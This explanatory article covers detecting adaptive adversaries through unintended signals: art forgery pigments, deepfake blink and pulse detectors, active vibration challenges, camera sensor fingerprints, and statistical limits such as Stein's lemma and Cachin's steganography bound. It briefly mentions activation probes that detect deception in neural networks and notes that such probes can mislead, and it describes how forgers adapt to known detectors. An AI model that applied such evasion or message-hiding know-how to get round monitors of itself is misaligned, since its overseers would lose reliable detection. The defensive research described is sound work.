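# Catching adaptive adversaries through signals they do not know to fake

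## What unintended signals are and how detection is measured

Detection through unintended signals catches forgers, malware writers, fraudsters and other adversaries by traces they did not mean to leave. For example, the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi painted a picture of red horses that passed as a 1914 work by the expressionist Heinrich Campendonk. Its paint contained titanium white in a crystal form, rutile, that chemists first synthesised in 1938, as Blumenroth, Nieberle and Heydenreich explain in *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen kunsttechnologischer Untersuchungen* (2014). Beltracchi had been unable to fully remove an older painting from the canvas, so he had built its main diagonal into his own composition to make it less likely to stand out in an X-ray. He had also had some of his paints analysed in a laboratory and had checked pigments for titanium white, the latter according to Nicholas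 Eastaugh, a scientist who examined the picture. Michalska (2012), in *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi*, reports Eastaugh's view that the pigment got in by accident.

An **unintended signal** is a measurable trace of an activity that the actor did not mean to produce and may not know about. The pigment qualifies because Beltracchi did not know he was leaving it, although he knew that titanium white could expose him. A **side channel** is a route by which someone can observe an unintended signal, such as power draw, timing or the noise of a camera sensor. The term comes from computer security, where the observer is usually the attacker. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes someone who infers a secret from a program's running time, memory use, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.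 When a defender looks for malware or fraud, the defender is the observer. Researchers can also look for signals in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. They read these with a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception.

An **adaptive adversary** is a person or AI system that changes its behaviour in response to a detector. Standard statistical testing assumes that the data do not react to the test. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) drops that assumption. Its example is an analyst who must decide whether a given camera took an image while an adversary tries to delete the traces the camera left. How an adversary attacks depends largely on what it knows about the detector. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) points out that an image forger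 who knows only the type of detector can train a substitute and practise on that. A forger who also knows which features the detector measures can try to match them directly.

### Why a signal goes unfaked

Adversaries leave a signal unfaked because they don't know to fake it, because faking it would take too much money or effort, or because faking it would defeat the purpose of the activity. How long a detector keeps working depends a good deal on which reason applies.

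An adversary may be ignorant of a signal because they have never heard of it or because, like Beltracchi, they do not realise that it is present. The missing blink in early fake videos is another example of ignorance.

Some detectors are harder to evade than others. Cybersecurity analysts often picture this with the "Pyramid of Pain", the analyst David Bianco's ranking of the things a defender can look for. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains that adversaries need more resources to evade detection higher up the pyramid. The project comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a cybersecurity research group at the US non-profit MITRE, whose *Definitions* page defines a detector's robustness as the effort, time and money an adversary needs to evade it. At the bottom of the pyramid, changing one byte of a malicious file defeats a detector that looks for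 that exact file. Renaming a program defeats a detector that looks for the name, but evading one that looks for the program's behaviour takes more work because the adversary has to change what the program does.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense places behaviours that are "unavoidable by any implementation" of an attack at the top of the pyramid. An attacker can't avoid these through extra effort, because the attack depends on them. Someone stealing files, for example, has to read them, and can evade a detector that looks for this only by abandoning the theft. But innocent people read files too, and the Center accepts that detectors high on the pyramid have more trouble avoiding false alarms than those at the bottom. The signals that are hardest to fake may therefore be poor at telling attackers from innocent people.

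Only the first of these protections depends on the adversary's ignorance, and disclosure can end it in a day. After the trial, Beltracchi said in an interview quoted by Blumenroth and colleagues that he had now read all the scientific reports and could paint pictures nobody would unmask. His boast is weak evidence of what he could do, but it shows where he got his information. The reports did not, however, make period paint cheaper or laboratory checks more reliable. A signal the adversary knows about may still be hard or expensive to fake, and the detector then works for as long as that remains true.

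### Scoring a detector

Most detectors score each case and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The **detection rate** is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Treating any titanium white as proof of a fake would produce false positives, since a restorer can retouch a genuine old painting with modern paint. To rule out retouching, Blumenroth and colleagues had to compare many points on the canvas and also examine it under a microscope and ultraviolet light.

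Neither rate means much alone, because moving the threshold changes both. *Deepfake*, a review of how researchers measure fake-media detection, explains that at the lowest threshold the detector flags everything and both rates are 100%, while at the highest it flags nothing and both are zero. The **AUC**, or AUROC, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random innocent one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives the medical version, the chance that a random patient scores higher than a random healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the average includes thresholds that nobody would use in practice, a detector with a high AUC can still catch few bad cases at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

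AUC also leaves out the **base rate**, the share of bad cases among all cases examined. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* compared prediction models and found that AUC changes little when the base rate changes. That is convenient for comparing models, but it means AUC doesn't show the people acting on the alarms how many will be false. When bad cases are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* therefore treats the false-positive rate as the limiting factor.

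All these figures depend on the cases in the test. A **held-out test** uses kinds of cases on which nobody trained the detector, such as fakes from another tool or a later year. A test on a random tenth set aside from the training collection is much easier to pass. Weak testing is common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) looked for ten pitfalls in published papers and found at least three in every one. It also surveyed the people who wrote those papers. Of those who answered, 92% agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is frequent in the field, and 77% said the same of neglecting the base rate. Even a good held-out test is limited because it contains only fakes that already exist, most of them made by people who had never heard of the detector.

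### The mathematics of imperfect imitation

Suppose that a forger does know of a trait and imitates it, though not perfectly. The defender can make up for a small remaining difference by collecting more observations, and a result called Stein's lemma gives the rate of exchange. Write P for the distribution of the trait among honest cases and Q for its distribution among fakes. The defender fixes a false-positive rate and then picks the test that misses the fewest fakes. This arrangement suits problems in which the two errors carry very different losses, as *On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (2023) notes. After n independent observations the chance of missing a fake falls roughly as

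exp(−nD)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, also called relative entropy. To compute it, take each possible observation, divide its probability under P by its probability under Q, take the logarithm, and average the result over honest cases. P comes first for a reason. A fake gets through when its record looks honest, and D measures how quickly that becomes improbable when the observations really come from Q.

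For a yes/no trait with probability p among honest cases and q among fakes, the formula, which *Adaptive detection of Rabi signals under composite hypotheses* (2026) uses for a problem in physics, is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If 50% of honest cases and 40% of fakes show the trait, then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.0204. A detector that uses only one observation has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. If the forger halves the gap, so that 45% of fakes show the trait, D drops to about 0.0050, and the defender needs four times as many observations for the same exponent.

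| Share of fakes with the trait (honest cases: 50%) | D | Observations until exp(−nD) reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0204 | about 226 |
| 45% | 0.0050 | about 916 |
| 49% | 0.0002 | about 23,000 |

The factor of four holds generally for small gaps, because D is then close to the square of the gap divided by 2p(1 − p). A forger who closes nine-tenths of the gap therefore makes the defender collect about a hundred times as much data. Forgers can also keep n small by selling only one painting under each false name, or by moving each stolen sum through a new account. A thousand frames of one video also count as fewer than a thousand independent observations.

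These exponents give only approximate error rates. The full expression is exp(−nD + o(n)), where o(n) is a remainder that grows more slowly than n but can still be large enough to matter. In the example, with a false-positive rate of about 5% and 226 observations, the exponential term is 1%, but a direct calculation with the normal approximation puts the real chance of a miss at 8 or 9%. With fakes at 45% and 916 observations, the chance is again 8 or 9%. The fourfold ratio in observations therefore holds, but the 1% is too low by a factor of about eight. *On the Exponential Approximation of Type II Error Probability* (2019) calls the exponential a useful proxy even when samples are not large. That seems right for comparing two situations, but the exponential is too inaccurate to quote as a detector's miss rate. The simple form also assumes that observations are independent and come from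 the same distribution, which is false if a forger changes technique partway through.

The limiting case is D = 0. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, analyzes it for steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking ones. Two prisoners exchange letters, and a warden must decide whether a letter is ordinary or carries a hidden message. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy D between ordinary letters and those with hidden messages. If D is zero, the distributions are identical, the scheme is "perfectly secure", and no test beats guessing. If D is small but positive, the warden can do slightly better than guessing. A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−D, with D now in bits. Cleverer analysis cannot lower this bound, because processing the same observations in a fixed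 way never increases the relative entropy.

If ordinary letters were strings of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden among them, but Cachin warns that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The guarantee depends on how accurately we describe what honest cases look like and what the defender can observe. Two other Beltracchi fakes show how a defender can get around a D of zero. X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements, found no suspicious pigment in them, but Raman spectroscopy then found phthalocyanine blue, a modern synthetic pigment. A new side channel gives the defender new observations, and the forger's D on those may be far from zero.

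### Detectors that depend on a secret

Cryptographers have long distrusted security that depends on the enemy's ignorance. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and devices, which too many people hold for them to stay secret through a campaign, but not the key. The modern form of **Kerckhoffs's principle**, as Petitcolas (2023) gives it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that security must lie in the choice of keys alone, with everything else treated as public, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

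A detector that relies on an adversary's ignorance breaks the principle on both counts. Its secret is the design itself, namely which trace reveals a fake. Anyone who operates the detector, publishes it or explains it in court can reveal that secret, and the defender can't replace it like a key, because someone first has to discover another trace. Secrecy keeps the detector effective for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the error rates.

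*Steganography Security* (2018) argues that in message hiding, too, only the key should need to stay secret. Designers can bring a detector closer to this principle by selecting its features at random, as *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation* proposes for image forensics. The forger may know every feature the analyst could use without knowing which ones count this time, and the analyst can easily change the selection. Random selection gives no protection against a forger who matches all of the features at once.

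### Measuring adaptation time

**Adaptation time** is the time or number of rounds between a detector's first use or publication and the first fakes that pass it. The easiest way to estimate it is to subtract the detector's publication date from the date of the first published report of a fake that passed. This can overestimate adaptation time, because the detector does not notice the fakes that pass it, and the first success may long predate the first report. It can also underestimate adaptation time if a researcher demonstrates an evasion before any real forger has a use for it.

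In computer security, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) measured how long attackers exploit software flaws before anyone discloses them. For *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, they searched old download records from 11 million computers for the first appearance of each file that analysts had since recognised as malicious. Attackers had exploited the 18 flaws they identified for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. Nobody had previously known that 11 of the 18 were exploited before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras regard the durations as lower bounds. The figure describes the delay in reporting rather than the time attackers take to adapt, because these attackers were exploiting flaws and not responding to a particular detector.

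In the lab, researchers can measure adaptation by counting the rounds it takes for an attacker's fakes to get through. In each round, the attacker sees the detector and produces new fakes, and the defender then retrains the detector. The count shows how quickly a willing attacker with a known degree of access can adapt, but not how long real adversaries take to learn about a detector or decide to evade it.

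Where archives exist, researchers can run old detectors on dated material. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of the spam filter SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on more than two million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in each release matched less spam after its release date, except for those in the newest release, which had barely been out. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but under 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues interpreted this as spammers dropping tactics once filters caught them. Part of the decline probably occurred because developers build a filter from the previous year's spam, and spam also changes for reasons other than avoiding filters.

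Individual spam tricks had very different histories. Disguising words with HTML code declined after a 2004 release began to detect it. Illegal characters in subject lines became more common after detection and declined only after 2008, possibly because some spammers were using old software or because the trick was still worth using. A single adaptation time for "spammers" would hide these differences, so anyone estimating it has to state whether they are measuring the time until the first fake passes or until most do.

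## Blinking and heartbeat in fake videos

A **deepfake** is a video in which a neural network has generated or replaced a person's face. Deepfakes became common in early 2018, after a program called DeepFake became publicly available. It performed face swaps, replacing the person's face in each frame of a video with a generated face of someone else. Researchers soon looked for things that living people produce without trying and that a generated face might lack, above all blinks and a pulse. Within about a year, deepfakes began to blink, so a missing blink was no longer a reliable sign. Many fakes turned out to have a pulse already, and some detectors that seemed to look for one were mostly measuring something else.

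### The missing blink

After watching many deepfakes and making some of their own, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist then at the University at Albany, and one of his students noticed that the faces hardly blinked, and some did not blink at all, as Lyu recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Outsmarting Deepfake Video*. This happened because the network learned to generate a person's face from a large number of photographs of that person, few of which showed closed eyes. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment would catch someone mid-blink about 7.5% of the time, but the share is much lower among the pictures people choose to put online.

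People blink an average of 17 times a minute at rest, 26 in conversation and 4.5 while reading, according to Li and colleagues (their draft gives the reading rate as 4.5 per second, evidently a slip). If blinks came independently at the resting rate, only about one genuine 30-second clip in 5,000 would contain none. At the reading rate, about one in ten would. Li and colleagues note that many of the politicians in talking-head videos are probably reading, so a lack of blinking is much weaker evidence of fakery in a televised statement than in a conversation.

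To count blinks, a program must decide in each frame whether the eyes are open. Li and colleagues' program finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position and size, and cuts out a rectangle around each eye. A convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, converts each rectangle into a list of features. A recurrent network, which carries information over from earlier frames, then estimates the probability that the eye is closed. The earlier frames help when the eye is small or blurred, because an eye that showed no sign of closing a moment ago is probably still open.

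Li and colleagues collected 50 genuine videos of about 30 seconds, each of a different person and each with at least one blink, and labelled both eyes in every frame. They trained their program on 40 videos and tested it on the other 10. It reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for a version without the recurrent network and 0.79 for a simple ratio of the eye's height to its width. These figures measure how well each method tells open eyes from closed ones in real videos. Li and colleagues also made 49 fakes and called the performance on them promising, but they gave neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) nevertheless listed the blink detector at 99% in a table of the accuracies of forensic methods.

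The University at Albany's *Exposing Fake Videos* (2018) announced the detector on 20 June. A few weeks after the team put a draft of its paper online, it received anonymous emails with links to YouTube deepfakes whose subjects opened and closed their eyes more normally, according to a WIRED story quoted in Schneier's *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018). Measured by the first fakes to pass, adaptation took a few weeks. That estimate rests on one anecdote, however, and the people who made those videos may never have read the draft and may simply have used better pictures. By 2019 the change was widespread enough for Lyu to write in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that the latest generation of deepfakes had adapted. Even the unconvincing deepfake of March 2022, in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to call for surrender, showed him blinking.

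Forgers adapted quickly because it was easy to do. Lyu said in 2018 that a skilled forger only had to add pictures of the person blinking, according to the security company Sophos. He also said that his team had a more effective technique and would keep it quiet for the time being: "We have a little advantage over the forgers right now". Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, also withholds the code for his detector, which learns how one particular person moves and speaks, in the hope of slowing forgers down, Communications of the ACM reports.

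Lyu's next detectors relied on flaws he thought forgers would find hard to fix. Face-swap programs of the time generated a flat picture of a face and then rotated and stretched it to fit the head. The stretching distorted the pixels, and the nose often pointed in a slightly different direction from the head. Knowing about these flaws did not help a forger much, because correcting them required a better generator. But the flaws existed only because the programs pasted a face onto someone else's head, and many newer programs generate the whole scene instead.

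### Reading a pulse from skin colour

Li and colleagues had named breathing and pulse as other signals that a generator might miss. The pulse looked especially promising because viewers can't see it, so forgers had no reason to reproduce it, and because a network can't learn from still photographs how skin colour changes over time.

Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it. With each heartbeat, the vessels in the face fill with blood, and the skin reflects slightly less light until they empty again. The change is too faint to notice, but an ordinary camera records it. **Remote photoplethysmography** (rPPG) recovers the pulse from the video.

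The program first finds the face in each frame and, in careful versions, corrects for head movement. It then averages the red, green and blue values over an area of skin, which cancels much of the noise in individual pixels. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second become three series of 300 numbers. These still contain every change in the lighting. CHROM, a method that Gerard de Haan and Vincent Jeanne published in 2013, removes much of this by comparing the colours with each other. It divides each series by its average over time to get R, G and B, and then computes

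X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

pulse signal = X − αY

where α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. Suppose that a lamp flickers and brightens all three colours by 1%. X and Y both rise by 1%, α is 1, and the subtraction removes the flicker. A heartbeat changes the three colours by different amounts, so part of it remains.

The last step is to find the heart rate. A filter keeps only frequencies that a human heart can produce, usually about 0.7 to 4 Hz, or 42 to 240 beats a minute. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, then shows which one is strongest. A peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats a minute.

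Ciftci and colleagues built FakeCatcher, an early deepfake detector, on this technique. They compared the pulse to the mark on a genuine banknote, because physics and biology produce it in every real video through a process that generators do not model. Their central claim was that fakes do not preserve biological signals across the face or over time. FakeCatcher therefore extracts two signals, one from the green channel and one from a CHROM-type method, from each of the left cheek, the right cheek and the middle of the face. It then checks how regular the six signals are and how well they agree.

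In one test, Ciftci and colleagues gave the program pairs of unlabeled videos, one real and one fake, and it separated them correctly 99.39% of the time. On single videos, its accuracy was 96% for FaceForensics, a research collection of manipulated faces; 94.65% for its successor, FaceForensics++; 91.50% for Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps; and 91.07% for videos the team had gathered from the web.

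These results seemed to have an explanation that other detectors lacked. But nobody had measured the heart rates of the people in FaceForensics++ or Celeb-DF during filming. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) point out in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* that this makes it hard to verify whether a detector is detecting a pulse or some quirk of the dataset.

### Heartbeats that fakes inherit

In 2025, researchers in Berlin filmed 12 people in a studio under even lighting while recording some of their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram. They used the recordings to make 858 face swaps with their own network and 32 more with DeepFaceLive, an open-source program that swaps faces in real time. They then measured the pulse in the fake videos.

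The researchers found a heart rate in every fake video, and it followed that of the person in the source video, the recording whose movements and expressions the fake copies. The median correlation between the two heart rates was 0.55 for fakes from the Berlin network and 0.89 for those from DeepFaceLive. The average error against the measured heart rate was 1.80 beats a minute for genuine videos, 1.85 for the Berlin fakes and 3.24 for the DeepFaceLive fakes. The participants were sitting still, so their heart rates probably varied too little for correlation to be a good measure of accuracy, which may explain why the Berlin fakes had the smaller error despite their weaker correlation.

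No forger had tried to fake this pulse. A face-swap network builds each new face from the corresponding frame of the source video, and apparently carries over the slight changes in skin colour along with the expression. The pulse signal was weaker than in genuine videos, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −3.35 decibels against −1.97, but still strong enough to give the right heart rate. The fakes in FaceForensics++ were less consistent, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.91. The Berlin team's explanation is that earlier studies used low-quality videos and that better face swaps keep the pulse. If so, there is no adaptation time to measure, because developers were improving the picture for viewers and preserved the pulse as a side effect.

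Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group. They took 198 videos of 81 people from two pulse-research collections, in which a sensor on the body had recorded the true pulse. From these they made 594 face swaps and 594 motion transfers, in which a network animates a person with the head movements and expressions of someone in another video. The face swaps kept much of the pulse, but motion transfer destroyed most of it. The average error in heart rate was 3.1 beats a minute for the real videos, 5.7 for the face swaps and 12.5 for the motion transfers.

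Yang and colleagues also tried to tell real videos from fake ones by how far the recovered pulse wave differed from the sensor's. The best single measure gave an AUC of 0.655 for face swaps and 0.934 for motion transfers. A detector in ordinary use has no sensor reading to compare with, so these figures indicate how much of the pulse survives, not how well a detector would perform.

To detect fakes with inherited heartbeats, the Berlin team looked at where blood flows in the face. The pattern of flow depends on anatomy, and a fake may copy the overall rhythm without copying the pattern. A network they trained on maps of local blood flow reached an AUC of 0.874. They call this result preliminary because it comes from a subset of their own recordings, and they expect that an attacker may try to imitate the maps as well.

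### What the pulse detectors measure

If face swaps inherit a pulse from the source video, a pulse detector should work best on fakes that have no source video. Talking-face generators produce such fakes by animating a single photograph to match a sound recording, so there is no filmed heartbeat to carry over.

Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) tested this case in July in *PulseGuard*. They used 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 20,279 talking-face fakes from seven generators, all from Celeb-DF++, an extended version of Celeb-DF. No celebrity appeared in both the training and test data. A network called RhythmFormer extracted a pulse signal from stretches of 160 frames, and a small second network judged whether the signal came from a real video. The overall AUC was 0.826, but it ranged from 0.617 to 0.937 depending on the generator. When they left a generator out of training and tested on its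 fakes, the AUC averaged 0.754. They also ran DeepFakesON-Phys, an older pulse detector whose developers had reported an AUC of 0.999 on face swaps, and its AUC on talking faces was 0.576.

Harraq and Aldwairi reported an AUC of 0.826 from the pulse signal alone, but warned that they had not shown that the signal came from the heart. Their second paper, *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq 2026), showed in November that most of the signal probably did not come from the heart.

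The first reason for suspicion was that a cruder method worked better. On talking faces, the plain CHROM signal reached an AUC of 0.998, while RhythmFormer, a model built to recover a pulse, reached 0.869. If the detectors relied on a heartbeat, the better estimate of it should have given the higher AUC. Harraq then applied CHROM to a patch of background with no skin in it and again got 0.998. The average colour of the whole frame gave 0.999 without face detection. The table gives the AUC of the CHROM signal for three kinds of fakes.

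| Signal | Talking faces | Face swaps in Celeb-DF++ | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.694 |
| Background | 0.998 | 0.720 | 0.537 |
| Face, frames shuffled | 0.521 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Face, 0.7–4 Hz only (heart rate) | 0.943 | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Face, 4–12 Hz only | 0.992 | 0.798 | 0.637 |

Shuffling the frames reduced the detector to guessing, so the signal lay in how the colours changed over time. More of that signal was at frequencies above the heart-rate band than within it. For face swaps, the heart-rate band was nearly useless. Differences in file format did not explain the result, because the AUC for talking faces stayed at 0.986 or higher when Harraq gave real and fake videos the same resolution, frame rate and encoding.

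Harraq also altered the colour signals to see what would change the detector's classifications. The detector normally accepted 2.0% of the talking-face fakes as real, and 2.5% when an artificial pulse was added. Removing everything above 8 Hz raised the rate to 97%. Adding colour changes between 12 and 12.5 Hz to real videos, at the strength found in fakes, made the detector classify 99.8% of them as fake. It was relying on a flicker that viewers would not notice and that was too fast to come from a heartbeat. At 25 frames per second, 12.5 Hz is the fastest change a video can contain, with a colour going up in one frame and down in the next.

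A forger who had read about pulse detectors and added a heartbeat would therefore have gained almost nothing, while one who smoothed out the flicker for some other reason might have passed. Smoothing is less certain to work in practice, because Harraq altered the extracted signals. A forger would have to alter the video itself, which could leave other traces.

To find the source of the flicker, Harraq regenerated 199 real videos from their own frames. When a generator called LivePortrait animated the face from the first frame alone, the CHROM signal distinguished the result from the original with an AUC of up to 0.931. When LivePortrait rebuilt each frame from the same frame of the original, the AUC was 0.582. So at least part of the flicker seems to come from animating a still picture. Harraq suggests that the generator makes small colour errors in every frame, and that these errors are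 unrelated from one frame to the next. This remains a hypothesis. The flicker just below 12.5 Hz was also much stronger in the talking-face fakes than in these experiments, so part of it may come from how the generators encode their output.

Flicker could still be a useful unintended signal if it marked fakes from any source. Harraq tested this by running detectors trained on Celeb-DF++ on real videos from FaceForensics++. The face-based CHROM detectors classified over 99% of them as fake. Yet the one trained on talking faces flagged only 1% of a set of real YouTube videos that Celeb-DF's makers had collected the same way as their other real videos. The same kind of signal could also separate the real videos in Celeb-DF from those in FaceForensics++ perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The detectors had largely learned what one collection of real videos looks like and classified footage from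 elsewhere as fake. A detector based on CLIP, a general-purpose image network with no connection to pulses, also flagged more than 85% of the real FaceForensics++ videos.

A careless test can hide this. Harraq tested a weak detector that combined pulse and lip features on fakes from generators absent from its training data. Its AUC was 0.929 when the real videos in the test had also appeared in training, and 0.634 when Harraq kept the people in those videos out of training. Both tests used new generators, so the first also looked like a held-out test, even though the real half of its material had been used in training.

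*PulseGuard*'s results hold up better than those of the CHROM detectors. Its sampling was uneven, because Harraq and Aldwairi had taken real clips from the whole length of each video but fake clips only from the beginning. When Harraq corrected this in November by using the first 160 frames of every video, RhythmFormer's AUC stayed in the same range, at 0.869. RhythmFormer was also the only extractor that depended especially on heart-rate frequencies. Removing them made 13.7% of real videos look fake, compared with 5.1% and 1.4% when other bands of equal width were removed. But it was the weakest of the four detectors Harraq compared, and it did no better than chance on face swaps.

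The study included only about 100 real videos of nine people. Without a measured pulse, Harraq can show that the detectors mostly ignore the heartbeat, but not that the fakes lack one. Harraq also built most of the detectors for the study, following published designs, and DeepFakesON-Phys, the one published system that would run, scored 0.575 on talking faces. The findings therefore do not prove that FakeCatcher relied on flicker in 2019. One early hint that it may have is that Ciftci and colleagues, as the Berlin team noted, separated real from fake better with frequencies between 4.68 and 15 Hz, well above any normal heart rate, than with those of a human pulse.

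Harraq recommends also testing pulse detectors on the background, on shuffled frames, on frequencies outside the heart-rate band and on real videos from other sources. These tests don't require new heart recordings. Similar checks matter for other detectors with a plausible explanation for why they work, including probes of language models, which can also measure something other than what their designers intended.

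### Videos from current generators

Much of this research concerned programs that edit or animate a picture of a face, but current generators such as Google's Veo and Alibaba's Wan can produce an entire scene from a written description. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues assembled a benchmark of such videos in *DF26* (September 2026). It contains 271 real clips of one person speaking, in settings such as a press room or a studio interview, and 2,420 generated clips from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a description of each real clip with an AI model's help and gave it to every generator. All clips are silent and last five seconds.

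They tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. The two that track changes over time had reached AUCs of 0.943 and 0.923 on Celeb-DF++, but fell to 0.498 and 0.631 on the new clips. The best of the nine reached 0.697. Some results were far below 0.5. One detector scored 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real video.

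People did little better, recognising 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes in 232 sessions, mostly with students from technical universities. When one generator, LTX 2.3, worked from the first frame of a real video, they recognised only 25.2% of its fakes. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so for practical purposes they could not tell these fakes from real clips. Three of the detectors reached AUCs of about 0.8 on those same clips, so the fakes still carried traces that people could not see.

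Retraining partly restored detection performance. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo, in one of the three settings. In the other two settings, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 for Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 for Veo, though it had trained on no clips from either. It did not improve for Kling, another commercial generator. Training on clips from Wan instead left the average AUC almost unchanged, and training on clips from LTX lowered it. A defender can't tell in advance which generator's traces will help detect videos from the next one.

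The benchmark does not include blink or pulse detectors, so it measures visual detection in general. Its short clips would cause problems for both, because at the resting blink rate about one genuine five-second clip in four would contain no blink, and the Berlin team's pulse reader needs at least ten seconds of video. A forger who releases only short clips also gives the defender few observations.

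### Provoking a signal

All of these detectors only observe the video. A defender on a live video call can instead use an **active challenge**, which changes something in the scene and checks whether the face responds as a real one would. *Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) presents an active challenge for smartphone calls, named SFake. Its motivating case was an employee who transferred 25 million dollars after a video conference with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

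SFake makes the caller's phone vibrate. The vibration moves the phone by only about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, but the camera loses focus slightly, so a real face blurs when the motor runs and sharpens when it stops. A face-swap program replaces the face with a generated one, and the change in blur is too slight for the program to reproduce accurately.

For each check, the calling app sets how long each vibration cycle lasts and for what share of it the motor runs. The app zooms in on the face and picks areas with strong edges, leaving out the eyes and eyebrows because blinks and frowns would disturb the measurement. It measures the sharpness of these areas in every frame for four seconds, which gives 120 numbers. A filter then keeps mainly the frequencies of the chosen vibration pattern, and a small neural network classifies whether the result matches that pattern.

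Xie and Luo recorded 15 people with eight models of phone, cut the recordings into 1,500 clips, and made a fake version of every clip with each of five face-swap programs. They trained SFake's network only on fakes from DeepFaceLive. Its accuracy was 98.8% on those fakes and between 95.2% and 96.8% on fakes from the other four programs, which were held out of training. SFake would still produce many false alarms in everyday use. If 5% of genuine calls failed the check and one call in 1,000 were fake, the app would raise more than 50 false alarms for every fake it caught.

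The conditions were also favourable, with the phone in a holder 20 centimetres from the face. When a person held the phone, accuracy dropped to 58% because hand tremor moved the picture. Xie and Luo brought it back to 92% by tracking the outline of the face and moving the measured areas with it. Accuracy also fell sharply at video resolutions below 1920 by 1080 pixels, which a poor connection can easily cause.

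SFake comes closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than a blink detector does. The method can be public because the app can choose a new vibration pattern for each check, like a new key. Xie and Luo argue that this would make SFake hard to get past even for an attacker who knows the method. They did not test such an attacker, and the comparison with a key is imperfect because the attacker holds the phone that vibrates. An attacker could read the pattern from the phone's motion sensor and blur the generated face to match. The blur would have to be added during the call, with the right timing and strength, which may be difficult. But when Xie and Luo zoomed in further and made the blur stronger, two of the five programs already copied some of it, and accuracy fell to between 83% and 84%.

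## Sensor noise in photographs

Every digital camera leaves a faint fixed pattern in its pictures, because no two pixels on its sensor respond to light exactly alike. Forensic examiners use this pattern, called **photo-response non-uniformity** (PRNU), to work out which camera took a photograph. The pattern comes from the hardware, so even a photographer who knows about it can't switch it off. A forger can copy it into a picture taken with another camera, but the copying leaves a second trace. On recent phones, built-in image processing also causes false matches in unforged pictures.

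### Matching a photograph to a camera

Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel record slightly too much or too little light, by a percentage that stays the same for the life of the sensor. A pixel that overstates the light by 1% reads 202 instead of 200, and 20.2 instead of 20. The pattern of errors is therefore stronger in bright areas than in dark ones, though it disappears in overexposed areas, where every pixel is at its maximum.

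The examiner first has to separate the pattern from the scene. A denoising program makes a smoothed copy of the photograph, and the examiner subtracts this copy from the original:

W = I − F(I)

Here I is the photograph, F(I) is the denoised copy and W is the residual. Most of the residual is still something other than the sensor pattern, such as random noise from that exposure or fine texture that the program mistook for noise. These change from one photograph to the next while the pattern stays, so the examiner averages the residuals of n photographs from the same camera. The usual formula for the fingerprint K, calculated separately at each pixel, is

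K = (W₁I₁ + … + WₙIₙ) / (I₁² + … + Iₙ²)

Multiplying each residual by the brightness of its photograph gives more weight to bright pixels, which show the pattern more clearly. If the pattern adds 1 unit to a pixel's residual in every photograph and everything else varies randomly by about 5 units, the pattern is almost undetectable in one photograph, but averaging 100 reduces the random part to about 0.5 units. Pictures of a blue sky or a white wall work best because they contain little texture.

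To test a questioned photograph, the examiner computes its residual and correlates it with the fingerprint multiplied by the photograph's brightness. A program repeats this with one of the two shifted by every possible number of pixels. If the camera took the photograph, there should be a single sharp peak where the two line up. The **peak-to-correlation energy** (PCE) measures how far this peak stands out:

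PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / (average squared correlation at other shifts)

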